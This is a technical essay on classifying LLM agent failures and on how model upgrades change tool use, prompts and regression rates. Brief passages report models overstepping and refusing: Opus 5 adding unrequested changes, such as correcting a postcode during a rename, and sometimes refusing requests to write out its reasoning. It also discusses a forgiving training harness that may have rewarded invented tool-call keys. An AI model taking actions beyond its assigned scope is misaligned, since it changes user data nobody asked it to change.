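*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* sorts more than 130 published descriptions of failures into five types and attributes all the failures to one cause, the build-up of disorder. A single cause for every known failure doesn't help a developer choose between writing a better tool description and using a better model.

### One failure under four schemes

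Suppose an agent asks a database tool for all unpaid invoices. To save time, the tool returns the first 20 rows of a copy it made yesterday, with the status "ok". The full list has 4,310 rows, and several of the 20 customers have paid since. The agent reports that 20 invoices are unpaid and names them. The table applies four of the schemes to this example.

| Scheme | Likely label | Repair it suggests |
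|---|---|---|
| Winston and Just | Tool output, with a defect in the documentation | State in the tool description that results are saved previews |
| Shah and colleagues | Fault: input interpretation. Symptom: odd agent behaviour. Cause: mismatched data formats | Add the date and total row count to the result, and have the harness check them |
| MAST | Failure of task verification | Make the agent, or a second agent, check the total before answering |
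| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Monitoring failure, with weak state tracking | Train the model on tasks where results are partial or out of date |

All four labels and all four repairs are defensible, but the repairs differ in how much work they take and how widely they help. A line in the tool description is easy to add, though the model may overlook it. Adding the date and row count to the result puts the warning next to the data and helps every model that calls the tool. A second agent that saw only the same 20 rows would probably approve the answer. Training could help with many other tools, but it takes longest and most developers can't do it.

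A labeller could also reach different labels within one scheme. Under Winston and Just's categories, the stale copy becomes a tool error if the tool's designers promised current data, and the trace alone may not show whether they did.

### Overlaps, symptoms and automatic judges

Published examples show the same difficulty. CrewAI once failed to install on Windows because it depended on a library that doesn't support Windows. Shah and colleagues attribute this to dependency drift, but they don't say in their description of the case that the library had changed. Their separate category for platform compatibility seems to fit at least as well.

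*AgentRx* (2026) gives labellers a checklist of questions meant to reduce such overlaps. The labeller decides that an agent misunderstood the user if its plan pursued a different goal, or that it understood but skipped a step if it departed from a required action. The checklist helps when the trace shows the plan, but not when a failure falls between categories. For example, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint in order to agree, which doesn't fit cleanly into any single MAST mode.

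A label that seems to name the cause of a failure can describe only a symptom. Winston and Just counted 61 invented tools in one of Gorilla's test sets, but 13 of these were commands to run a script or program. The training data contained commands of this kind, but the evaluation software could not read them. A developer who trusted the label "hallucinated tool" would have tried to improve the model when the software's parser also needed work.

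A label can also describe a real behaviour that did not cause the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the MAST mode "incorrect verification" in 66% to 94% of failed runs, depending on the model, but also in 14% to 50% of successful ones. Studies that label only failed runs can't show how often a mode also occurs in successful runs.

Reading thousands of traces by hand is slow, so many studies have a language model assign the labels. *Ask Your Advisor* reports that MAST's automatic labeller matched expert annotations with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which would be about 74% if both figures describe the same labels.

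A judge that agrees with experts on one set of traces may not agree with them on another, or with other judges. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judges given identical inputs and definitions can disagree on detailed failure labels. Its judges saw only the final response and the correct answer, so they had little evidence of how a run had gone wrong. Access to the trace should help, but a list of possible failures can also bias the judge. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), a model predicted whether runs had succeeded. Its accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points when it first had to check each run against every failure category, because it then predicted failure too often.

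The labelling method can change the counts even when the categories stay the same. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web interfaces, used fixed rules to label 8,864 failed runs by five models. For 2,752 failed runs by one model, it used a language model to assign the labels. Both methods often found that agents had overshot a slider or lost an open menu, but *ComponentBench* cautions against comparing the percentages directly.

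### Shared or system-specific categories

MAST is a fixed list of failure types that anyone can apply. Cemri and colleagues, who created it, have since built AdaMAST, which generates a new list for each agent system from that system's traces. Only its three broad groups are fixed in advance, each defined by the repair needed: changing the harness or how it coordinates agents, changing an agent's role, or supplying knowledge about the task. A language model proposes categories within each group, removes duplicates and discards any without evidence in the traces.

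Four models then use the draft list to label traces they have not seen. AdaMAST accepts the list if their average pairwise agreement on the broad type of failure reaches a kappa of 0.75 and the list covers enough of the errors. Otherwise it merges, adds or renames categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Passing this test means models can apply the categories consistently. Cemri and colleagues are clear that it does not make the categories correct, and they tested correctness separately on TRAIL's traces, which experts had labelled. With the same models and instructions, the new categories matched the experts' broad failure areas with a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for TRAIL's own 20 categories.

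The strongest argument for such lists is that different systems fail differently. Across six kinds of task, AdaMAST's lists had an average Jaccard overlap (shared categories divided by all distinct categories in both lists) of 0.14. Two lists of 20 categories would have about this overlap if they shared five. The overlap rose to 0.50 when the researchers reduced the lists to broad families, such as looping or running out of context. So the systems' failures had a fair amount in common at a coarse level, and some of the remaining difference may be in wording.

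*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) found a similar pattern by hand. Errors in breaking down the task caused 34% of failures in one coding system and none in the two other systems, while badly written queries for performance data caused 42% of failures in a system for diagnosing faults in online services. The samples may be small, since these percentages could come from as few as 29 and 19 failures, and a coding agent rarely needs to write such queries anyway. Still, a general list of failures would probably not describe either category specifically enough to suggest a fix.

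The gain from a custom list is harder to establish. Cemri and colleagues had coding agents pause and check their work against different kinds of guidance, then measured how many software problems they solved:

| Guidance | SWE-agent with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 64.0% |
| The agent's own free-text critique | 60% | – |
| MAST | 68% | 67.3% |
| AdaMAST | 70% | 70.7% |

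SWE-agent attempted 50 problems once with each kind of guidance, so the two-point difference between MAST and AdaMAST is one problem. On Claude Code, with three runs of 50 problems, the difference is five problems out of 150. The SWE-agent figures suggest that having a list of named failures helps more than tailoring that list.

A ready-made list also helps developers notice failures they would otherwise miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building categories from local traces, but it describes an early home-made list that missed the project's main failures, even though public taxonomies covered related ones. The book acknowledges that the evidence for its procedure is limited and that the common advice to start with at least 100 traces has not been tested.

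Fixed categories matter most when comparing two versions of an agent. AdaMAST revises its list as the system changes, and in one long experiment 12 of 28 categories had stopped appearing by the 92nd round of changes to the agent. The agent may no longer have failed in those ways, or the same failures may have been recorded under new names. A sensible compromise is to keep a few broad categories fixed for counting, add categories specific to the agent beneath them to guide repairs, and relabel the old version's traces whenever the definitions change.

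### Why version drift is not a type of failure

In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) proposes 15 failure modes. The abstract and conclusion include "version drift" among them, but it is not one of the 15 in the numbered list, which include tool invocation errors, loss of context and failure to follow task constraints. Vinay defines version drift in a later discussion of deployment, as a provider's update that changes the format, reasoning style or tool calls of a previously stable workflow.

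Leaving version drift off the list was the better choice, because an update can make any of the 15 modes more or less common. For example, if a new model version starts adding invented fields to its calls, the failure is a tool invocation error, and the update is part of its explanation. A developer who files the failure under only one of the two categories loses either the type of error or its link to the update.

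Recording the model version in a separate field avoids the choice. Counts by failure type and version can then show changes in opposite directions, which a "version drift" category would hide. In Soni's tests, for example, newer Qwen models ignored fewer tool results than an older one but skipped more calls.

A labeller also can't recognise version drift from a single trace. An invented field looks the same whether the model has always added it or started last week, so the labeller needs a run of the old version on the same task. One run of each version is still weak evidence, because the same version can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another.

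## What a new model version changes in tool use

Switching an application to a new model can take one line of code. After the switch, the provider's API may reject requests it used to accept, and the developer sees an error. Other effects are easier to miss because every request still succeeds. For example, the agent may call fewer tools or cost more to run.

Providers list many of these changes in migration guides. The guides are reliable on settings and defaults, which the provider controls. They are less reliable on behaviour, because they rarely give frequencies and because providers want customers to upgrade. Labels such as "drop-in upgrade" can also mislead. Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 uses that label for the move from Opus 4.8, but also lists two breaking changes and several changes in behaviour. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers not to treat that model as a drop-in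 replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and to start from the smallest prompt that works.

### Requests that fail at once

Newer Claude models reject several kinds of request that older ones accepted. The server returns error 400, the standard code for an invalid request.

| Part of the request | Models that reject it | What to send instead |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed token budget for reasoning | Opus 4.7 and later | An effort level |
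| Non-default `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k`, which control randomness | Opus 4.7 and later | Instructions in the prompt |
| Reasoning switched off at the two highest effort levels | Opus 5 | Lower effort, or reasoning left on |
| Reasoning switched off at any level | Fable 5.2 | Lower effort |
| An order to call a tool | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | An instruction that names the tool |
| Earlier reasoning sent back after a change to the history | Fable 5.2 | A history that only grows |

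The last row affects harnesses that edit the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, each block of reasoning from Fable 5.2 is valid only if the system prompt, tool list and messages before it are unchanged. A harness that shortens an old tool result and then sends back the reasoning that followed it gets an error, and retrying the same request doesn't help. If an agent gets its tools from an outside MCP server without freezing the list, a tool added there mid-conversation also counts as an edit, even though the developer changed nothing.

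Developers can tell the API to discard the affected reasoning and continue. This removes the error, but the model then works without that reasoning and may write more tokens to make up for it. Anthropic describes this setting as a stopgap. Without the error, developers may not notice the change, so those who use the setting should at least log what the API discards.

Replacing a forced tool call can have a similar effect. With Opus 5, the developer of the account agent could require a call to `update_account`. Fable 5.2 does not support this, so Anthropic recommends leaving the choice to the model, naming the tool in the instructions and switching on strict mode. Strict mode guarantees the form of any call the model makes, but the model may not make one. Customers who manage their own encryption keys cannot use strict mode with Fable 5.2, so their code has to check each call.

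OpenAI has been moving tool calling from its older Chat Completions interface to its newer Responses API. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can call tools only through the Responses API. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can also call them through Chat Completions, but only with reasoning off. A developer who uses Chat Completions and wants tools and reasoning together therefore has to rewrite the part of the harness that talks to the model.

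### Reasoning on by default

Opus 4.8 reasons before answering only if the request turns reasoning on. Opus 5 reasons unless the request turns it off, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 always reason.

An application moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 without other changes would probably respond more slowly. It would also cost more, even at the same price per token, because Anthropic charges for reasoning as output even when it doesn't return the text. Some applications would crash because a reply can now begin with a block of reasoning, and their code assumes the first block is the answer (`content[0].text`). In a tool loop, the harness also has to return these reasoning blocks unaltered with the tool's result, or the API rejects the request.

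Switching reasoning off avoids these problems but introduces another. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that, with reasoning off, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its visible reply as ordinary text. In the account example, the support worker would see text resembling a call to `update_account`. The serving software would not recognise it as a call and would report a normal end of turn, so the harness would leave the loop. The account would keep its old name and nothing would raise an error. The stray text also stays in the conversation and affects later turns.

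Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens, but says it is most common in work with many tool calls, such as search. It recommends keeping reasoning on at low effort, which it says gives better results on most tasks for a similar cost. For applications that must keep reasoning off, it suggests telling the model that it may write a short sentence before a call and should say so when no tool fits. A harness can also check for the problem. According to Ronacher's reading of its code, Claude Code searches the model's visible text for leaked call markup and asks for another attempt if it finds any.

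Changes in how the API returns reasoning can affect what users see. Up to Opus 4.6, the API returned a summary of the reasoning by default. From Opus 4.7, it returns an empty field by default, so an application that showed the summary now shows a long pause. Fable 5.2 also moves the comments the model writes between tool calls, such as "Checking the invoice next", from ordinary text to reasoning blocks, so an interface built for Opus 5 would stop displaying them.

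Opus 5 may now refuse a prompt or tool description that asks it to write out its reasoning word for word or in a fixed format. Developers sometimes add a `reasoning` argument to a tool to audit the call later. Asking for a short explanation in that argument is safer than asking for the full reasoning. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so it can go unnoticed.

### More tokens for the same text

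Opus 4.7 introduced a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, and later Opus models also use it. The same text can take up to 35% more tokens than it did with Opus 4.6. The price per token has not changed, so the text can cost up to 35% more.

Old length limits also allow less text. The setting `max_tokens` caps the output of one request, including any reasoning. The API does not pass this number to the model, so the model can't shorten its reply to fit. Suppose an application has a limit of 1,000 tokens and moves from Opus 4.6 straight to Opus 5. In this made-up case, the reply is the same as before and the tokenizer has its largest effect:

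```
reply, old tokenizer                   700 tokens
reply, new tokenizer   700 × 1.35  =   945 tokens
reasoning, now on by default           300 tokens
total needed                         1,245 tokens
limit                                1,000 tokens
```

The reasoning comes first and leaves 700 tokens for a reply that needs 945, so the reply stops about three quarters of the way through. If the reply was supposed to end with a tool call, the harness receives an incomplete call or none. The API reports that the model hit its token limit, but a simple harness will exit as if the task were finished.

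The new tokenizer also affects limits on the input. If a harness summarises the conversation once it exceeds 150,000 tokens, in the worst case it would now do so after text that the old tokenizer counted as 111,000 tokens, and the agent would lose the details of early tool results sooner. A harness that estimates tokens from the number of characters may summarise too late, because its estimate stays the same while the true count rises.

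Images can use more tokens too. Opus 4.7 raised the limit on an image's longest side from 1,568 to 2,576 pixels. GPT-5.5 keeps images of up to 10.24 million pixels at full size by default, so an application with no image setting sends the model more detail after the upgrade. Both changes help agents that work from screenshots. But GPT-5.5 also shrinks images more than before when detail is set to `low`, so an application that uses that setting may send less detail.

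### The same effort level, a different amount of work

Providers let developers choose how much a model reasons by setting an effort level, such as `low`, `medium` or `high`. The number of tokens a level corresponds to can change between model versions. Anthropic changed it for each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 uses fewer reasoning tokens than earlier models at the same effort. A request left at `medium` may therefore differ in cost, speed and results after either upgrade.

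The effort setting also affects how often an agent uses its tools. Opus 4.7 tends to call tools less and reason more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic says gives better results in most cases. It also follows low effort settings more strictly. An agent that used to look up a record before answering may therefore stop doing so after an upgrade. Raising the effort or explaining in the prompt when to use a tool increases the number of tool calls.

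The default effort level can rise or fall between models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* compares current models and lists the default as `high` for Opus 5, `medium` for Opus 5.5 and `high` for Fable 5.2. An application that never sets the level would therefore drop one step when it moved to Opus 5.5 and return to `high` when it moved to Fable 5.2. Anthropic notes that the second move shows up only as different cost, latency and results. Fable 5.2 also costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, so the bill would more than double if the extra effort used more tokens.

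OpenAI warns that high reasoning effort can make results worse if the instructions conflict, or if the agent has open-ended access to tools and no clear point at which to stop. The agent may then search far more than the task needs.

Some developers control reasoning with a sentence in the prompt instead of the effort setting. Fable 5.1 usually skips reasoning when the prompt includes a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. An application that relied on the line to stay within a small `max_tokens` could, after switching to Fable 5.2, use up the limit on reasoning and return no text.

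### Instructions taken literally

Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as more literal than Opus 4.6, particularly at low effort. The newer model does not extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user didn't make. Suppose the account agent's system prompt says, "When you change a customer's name, add a line to the change log." An older model might also log a new billing address, because the rule's purpose is obvious, while a more literal model may log only new names. The developer would have to compare the log with the accounts to find the missing entries.

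If a code review prompt tells Opus 5 to report only serious problems, the model may follow the instruction strictly and report fewer bugs than its predecessor, even though Anthropic says it is better at finding them. Anthropic recommends asking for every problem and filtering the list in a separate step. Otherwise, a team could wrongly conclude from the shorter list that the new model is a worse reviewer.

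OpenAI says GPT-5.5 also takes prompts literally. Older prompts often prescribe every step, because earlier models needed the help. OpenAI says these steps can now narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. It advises using words such as "always" and "never" only for rules that have no exceptions.

GPT-6 Astra follows longer instructions than its predecessors but is more sensitive to other text in its input. Many coding agents load files of standing instructions, such as `AGENTS.md`, and unclear or conflicting guidance in one of these files can make the model stop early. A line that had no effect on older models could therefore stop the agent as soon as the model is upgraded. OpenAI suggests telling the model that the user's instructions take priority and asking it to quote the line that made it pause.

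Anthropic has had to rewrite Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison that Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model instead of one shared prompt. The prompt for the newest models is 80% shorter, while older models keep the full one. The team removed examples because the models did better without them. It also removed many of the prohibitions, which could confuse a model if they conflicted with what the user later asked. Shihipar said the rewrite had taken a lot of testing.

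### Delegation, questions and extra checks

Some harnesses let an agent start subagents, which are other agents that each do part of the job. Opus 4.7 started fewer subagents than Opus 4.6, and Opus 5 starts more than any earlier Opus model. A developer who added "use subagents where possible" to a prompt to get Opus 4.7 to delegate would probably get too many subagents from Opus 5 with the same prompt. The result may be just as good, but each subagent costs money and takes time to start and brief. Two subagents that can write to the same customer record can also overwrite each other's work.

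Anthropic suggests telling Opus 5 which tasks justify a subagent, or capping the number of subagents in the harness. Only newer versions of Claude Code have settings for such caps, so a team may need to update its harness before it changes its model. In an agentic coding product, Anthropic also observed Fable 5.2 starting subagents to review its own work at the highest effort levels, which Fable 5.1 did not do on the same tasks.

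GPT-6 Astra needs the opposite treatment, since OpenAI says it may delegate less than a developer wants. It also asks for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. This may prevent a mistake in a chat, but in an overnight job nobody is there to answer, so the agent stops with the work half done. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to finish everything it already has permission to do before it asks.

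Old instructions to check the work can also become wasteful. Opus 5 checks its work without being told to. Anthropic says that a prompt line such as "include a final verification step" makes the model check too much, and that removing the line saves tokens with no loss of quality. An application that keeps the line would use tokens on repeated searches and test runs that find nothing. Claude Code's prompt used to require the model to verify every change to a user interface. According to Cat Wu, the team now asks for this mainly after larger changes, because a user who wants one word corrected may not want the whole application started and tested.

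This advice does not apply to every model. OpenAI recommends telling GPT-5.5 which tests to run after a change, but says GPT-6 Astra may test small changes more than necessary. Anthropic also extends its advice to older harness code that adds separate verification steps. That makes sense when the step is another model call, but less sense when the harness compares a customer's record before and after an update, because that check uses no tokens and doesn't depend on the judgement of the model that made the change.

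Opus 5 may also add steps that nobody requested. An agent asked to rename an account might correct the postcode as well. Anthropic recommends stating the scope of narrow tasks explicitly, and a developer can give the agent a tool that changes only names.

### Small differences inside a call

Since the 4.5 generation of Claude models, a string in a tool call keeps any line break at its end, which the API used to remove. This affects tools that look for an exact match. Suppose an editing tool has to replace the last line of a file that doesn't end with a line break. If the model puts a line break after the text to be replaced, the tool finds no match, though the same call would have worked before.

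Since Opus 4.6, models may write some characters differently in the JSON of their tool calls. The name Café Nord can appear as it is or as `Caf\u00e9 Nord`. Both forms are valid, and a proper JSON parser reads them as the same name. A harness that searches the raw text for "Café" would miss the second form, even if that shortcut worked with every earlier model.

### Invented keys in Pi's edit calls

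Migration guides cover only the changes that a provider knows about and chooses to publish. *Better Models* describes another change, which Ronacher found while investigating a bug report in July 2026. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added invented keys to Pi's edit calls, but none of the older Claude models did.

Pi's schema puts the replacements in a list called `edits`. A rejected call might look like this:

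```json
{
  "path": "billing.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "days_to_pay = 30",
      "newText": "days_to_pay = 14",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

Without `requireUnique`, the call would be valid. The models also made up `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost`, `newText2` and many other names.

The failure depended heavily on what had happened earlier in the session. Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis, in which the model had read files and diagnosed a problem before writing a multi-line edit.

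| What Opus 4.8 received | Calls with invented keys |
|---|---|
| A fresh one-line request to edit a file | none |
| Baudis's session, continued | about 20% |
| The same session without its earlier reasoning | about half as many |
| The same session with strict mode | none |

He does not report the number of runs, which matters most for the last two rows. If strict mode had made no difference, 20 runs would still all have succeeded about 1% of the time (0.8^20 = 0.012), so even a modest number would be convincing. Strict mode also has an obvious mechanism in constrained decoding. The effect of removing the reasoning is harder to establish. Telling a 20% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 196 runs of each kind, by the usual formula for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

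```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)²
  = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01
  = 196
```

The failures did little harm to Pi users. If one edit call in five failed and each retry had the same chance of failing, an edit would take 1.25 calls on average. The user would notice a slower session and a higher bill, but the correct edit would eventually go through. A harness that stopped after the first rejected call would have lost every edit in that call, including the valid ones.

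### Training in a forgiving harness

Ronacher suspects that the newer models learned this habit in post-training. His argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic now trains its models partly in Claude Code or in a harness much like it.
2. That harness is forgiving. It accepts alternative names for arguments, such as `old_str` for `old_string`, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken characters and drops unknown keys.
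3. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A call with a stray key still completes the task in such a harness, so the model earns its reward and nothing discourages the key.
4. The same training strengthens one shape of editing tool. Claude Code's takes a file path, an old text, a new text and an optional setting called `replace_all`, with no list inside.
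5. In Pi the model meets a different shape. It has learned that an edit may end with one more optional field, but it has no learned name for that field here, so it produces a new one each time.

The third step can be made more exact. Let p be the probability that the model adds a stray key, R1 the average reward for runs with a stray key, and R0 the average for runs without one. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push that training gives to the habit is proportional to:

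```
p × (1 − p) × (R1 − R0)
```

A negative result means that training weakens the habit. The figures below are invented, with p = 0.2 and R0 = 0.80.

| What the training harness does with a stray key | R1 | Push on the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Drops it | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rejects the call and lets the model retry | 0.79 | −0.0016 |
| Rejects the call and ends the task | 0 | −0.128 |

As Ronacher argues, training in a harness that drops the key does nothing to discourage the model from producing it. But a harness that rejects the call discourages it very little if the model can try again and the reward depends only on finishing the task. Training in a stricter harness might therefore not have helped much unless Anthropic had also penalised the failed attempts. A lack of discouragement also only preserves an existing habit, so the explanation still needs its last two steps to account for where the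 keys come from.

These steps differ in how well the evidence supports them:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 add keys and older Claude models do not | Ronacher's tests |
| Claude Code drops unknown keys and accepts other names | His reading of the compressed code that Anthropic ships |
| Anthropic trains its models in a similar harness | Inference |
| Calls with stray keys earned rewards in training | Inference |
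| The invented keys stand in for `replace_all` | A guess, as he says himself |

The first step has some indirect support. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI has talked about training its models to use `apply_patch`, the editing tool in Codex, so it would not be surprising if Anthropic did something similar. Cat Wu told him that teams across Anthropic, including the researchers who train the models, work closely together, but did not describe the harness used in training. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly replied to Ronacher's hypothesis.

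Two of Ronacher's own observations complicate this hypothesis. He tested every OpenAI model available to him except GPT-5.6, and none showed the problem. Training a model on one particular tool is therefore evidently not enough to cause it, though training in a forgiving harness might be. He also found that Opus 4.5 adapted very well to other editing tools, even though Claude Code was already in wide use when Anthropic released that model. The hypothesis can hold only if something changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, such as a larger share of training in that harness.

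### Other explanations

Pi's format may simply be difficult. Ronacher believes, based on markers that Claude models sometimes leak, that the models write a simple argument as plain text but have to write a list of edits as JSON. The new text in an edit can run to hundreds of tokens, with every quotation mark and line break escaped. The model then has to choose between a closing brace and a comma, and the stray keys appear at exactly this point. The Zed code editor has also had trouble with nested edits. Its developers added a safeguard, *Guard against agent producing stringified arrays in edit tool*, for agents that send the whole list as a string. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why older models managed the format, unless the newer ones also write longer edits or put more of them in each call.

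A newer model could have more calls rejected just because it groups more edits into each call. If each edit has a 5% chance of gaining a stray key, a call with one edit fails 5% of the time and a call with four fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4). Counting stray keys per edit as well as per call would show whether this had happened.

The serving software might also contribute, by turning an attempt to end the call too early into an invented key. Ronacher thinks Anthropic may require valid JSON inside such arguments even when strict mode is off. If the model then tried to end the call before writing a required closing brace, the software would block the token that ends the call, making a comma more likely. After a comma, valid JSON requires another key, and the looser constraint accepts any name.

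The model may also copy from its own history, repeating a stray key from an earlier call in the session. This would explain why Ronacher needed particular transcripts, and perhaps why removing the earlier reasoning helped. But removing reasoning also shortens the input, so the improvement could come from the length alone. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length would separate the two effects. Copying is unlikely to be the whole cause if the older models stayed reliable on the same transcripts, but *Better Models* doesn't make clear whether Ronacher tested them on those transcripts.

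### Experiments that could decide

Anyone with access to Opus 4.8 could test these explanations by continuing the same sessions with small changes to the tool or the history. Each change should have a different effect depending on the cause:

| Change | If Claude Code's tool shaped the habit | If nested JSON is the difficulty | If the model copies its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a real, optional `replace_all` to each edit | The model uses it instead of inventing keys | Little change | Little change |
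| Replace the list with a single edit, but keep Pi's names | Some invented keys remain | They stop | Little change |
| Delete the stray keys from earlier calls | Little change | Little change | They mostly stop |

For the second change, the experimenter would also have to rewrite the session's earlier calls, because leaving them in the old format would confound the result. There could be more than one cause, so a partial effect in several rows is quite likely.

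Testing whether the model learned the habit from a forgiving harness requires training a model. Anthropic could take one partly trained model and continue training two copies on the same tasks, one with a harness that drops unknown keys and the other with a harness that rejects calls containing them and lowers the reward for each rejected call. If only the first copy went on to invent keys in Pi, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. Outsiders could do the same with an open-weight model, though a positive result would show only that such training can have this effect, not that it did so in Opus 4.8.

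### Later Claude models

It is unclear whether the newest models still invent keys. Ronacher left Fable out of his tests because he was unsure whether Anthropic's safety classifiers would silently send his requests to Opus instead. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with Opus 5, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Anthropic says that tool calling in Opus 5 stays consistent up to its input limit of a million tokens. If so, the model should cope better with long sessions, but the statement is general and includes no figures for unfamiliar tools.

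Developers can protect themselves without waiting for an answer. Ronacher used to be wary of constrained decoding because it can lower the quality of a model's output, but this bug made him much more favourable to it. Strict mode is the most direct remedy when the tool definitions are simple enough and the customer's account allows it.

Willison asks whether a harness like Pi should instead offer several editing tools and choose the one that suits the user's model. This might work better than forcing a model to write in an unfamiliar format, and Claude Code already adapts its prompt to each model. But Pi's developers would have to maintain every version of the tool and decide what to do when a user changes models mid-session, since the history would contain calls to a tool the new model doesn't have.

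## Why a reliable prompt can become unreliable after an upgrade

Developers usually write prompts by trial and error, adding a sentence or an example when the model fails on a request and stopping once it passes their tests. The finished prompt suits the model version they tested, including behavior they never noticed. If that version always writes dates as 2026-03-31, the developer has no reason to ask for that format. A later version that writes "31 March 2026" may then break the harness, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

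A success rate such as 95% applies to a prompt used with a particular model version. The same is true of tool definitions. Pi's editing tool worked well with older Claude models but less well with Opus 4.8, although the schema was the same for both.

### Two prompts change places

Suppose a developer tests two prompts on the old version, keeps prompt A because it scores higher, and later upgrades. The figures are made up.

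| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 95% | 88% | −7 points |
| Prompt B | 90% | 94% | +4 points |

A developer who reruns only prompt A will conclude that the new version is worse. A colleague who had chosen prompt B would conclude that it is better. With the best prompt for each version, the two are almost level, at 95% and 94%. The size of the mismatch is the difference between the two changes, which statisticians call an interaction:

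```
(88 − 95) − (94 − 90) = −11 points
```

If the upgrade had affected both prompts equally, the result would be zero.

Reversals like this happen with real models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, and counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's. They kept two prompts fixed while changing the model. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model gives the grade directly. With EXAM, it checks the passage against a list of questions about the query, and the grade is derived from the results.

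| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| EXAM | 39.0% | 45.1% |

The interaction here is about −26 points. On a second set of queries, UMBRELA fell by a similar amount and EXAM rose by one point. Many of the lost matches are probably near misses, since both models' wrong UMBRELA grades were off by about 1.3 on average. A search company using these grades to compare its ranking methods would still have had to recheck its results.

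An update can reverse which of two prompts is more accurate. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. One update they tested, from the March 2023 release of `gpt-3.5-turbo` to the June release, could reach developers who used that alias without their asking for it. After the update, accuracy with a plain instruction fell from 76.7% to 67.1%. With the same instruction and two worked examples, it rose from 73.3% to 77.4%.

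Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model with any prompt. The accuracies mostly show how often a model flagged harmless comments. The effect of an update also depended on the type of text. One earlier update improved results with all four prompts on these general comments, by 11.8 points on average, but worsened them with all four on discussions from the programming site GitHub, by 16.8 points.

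A favourite prompt's score can fall after an upgrade partly because its original score was lucky. If a developer tests ten prompts on 100 cases each, and all ten have a true success rate of 90%, the best will score roughly 94% by chance. On the new version its score will probably drop back towards 90%, even if the upgrade changed nothing that matters. Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh cases before the upgrade removes most of this effect.

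### Losses inside an improvement

A new version can also have a higher total score while failing test cases that the old version handled correctly. Each of these new failures is called a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) traces the idea to two papers from 2021. Yan and colleagues studied it in image recognition, and Xie and colleagues extended it to language processing.

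One of Sheng and Lu's examples is a school arithmetic problem. Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and every class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 gave the correct weekly income, $7,425. The newer Qwen3 answered $2,925, the income from 13 classes, apparently because it counted the classes from one weekday instead of five.

In a made-up test of 1,000 cases, the old version gets 900 right and the new one 930:

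| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version gains 70 cases and loses 40. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct cases that now fail:

```
negative flip rate = 40 / 900 = 4.4%
```

For a task with ten steps that the old version got right, and with each step independently facing this rate, the chance of at least one loss is:

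```
1 − (1 − 0.0444)^10 = 0.37
```

The new version would still complete more ten-step tasks overall, 48% (0.93^10) compared with 35% for the old version. But it would fail at 37% of the tasks that the old version completed, and customers have come to rely on those tasks.

In practice, losses are rarely independent, as with other errors over many steps. In the GitHub discussions that Ma and colleagues studied, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. If losses cluster similarly in an agent, they will recur in a few kinds of task and leave most tasks unaffected.

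Some studies divide the losses by all cases instead of by the previously correct ones. In the example above the difference is small (4.0% instead of 4.4%), but it is large when the old version was often wrong. Yu and colleagues write that GPT-5 mini lost 28.0% of GPT-4o mini's correct UMBRELA grades, but the 28.0% must be a share of all grades, which means that nearly half of the previously correct ones were lost. GPT-4o mini was right 56% to 60% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct grades would have left at least 40% of all grades correct, and GPT-5 mini was right at most 39% of the time.

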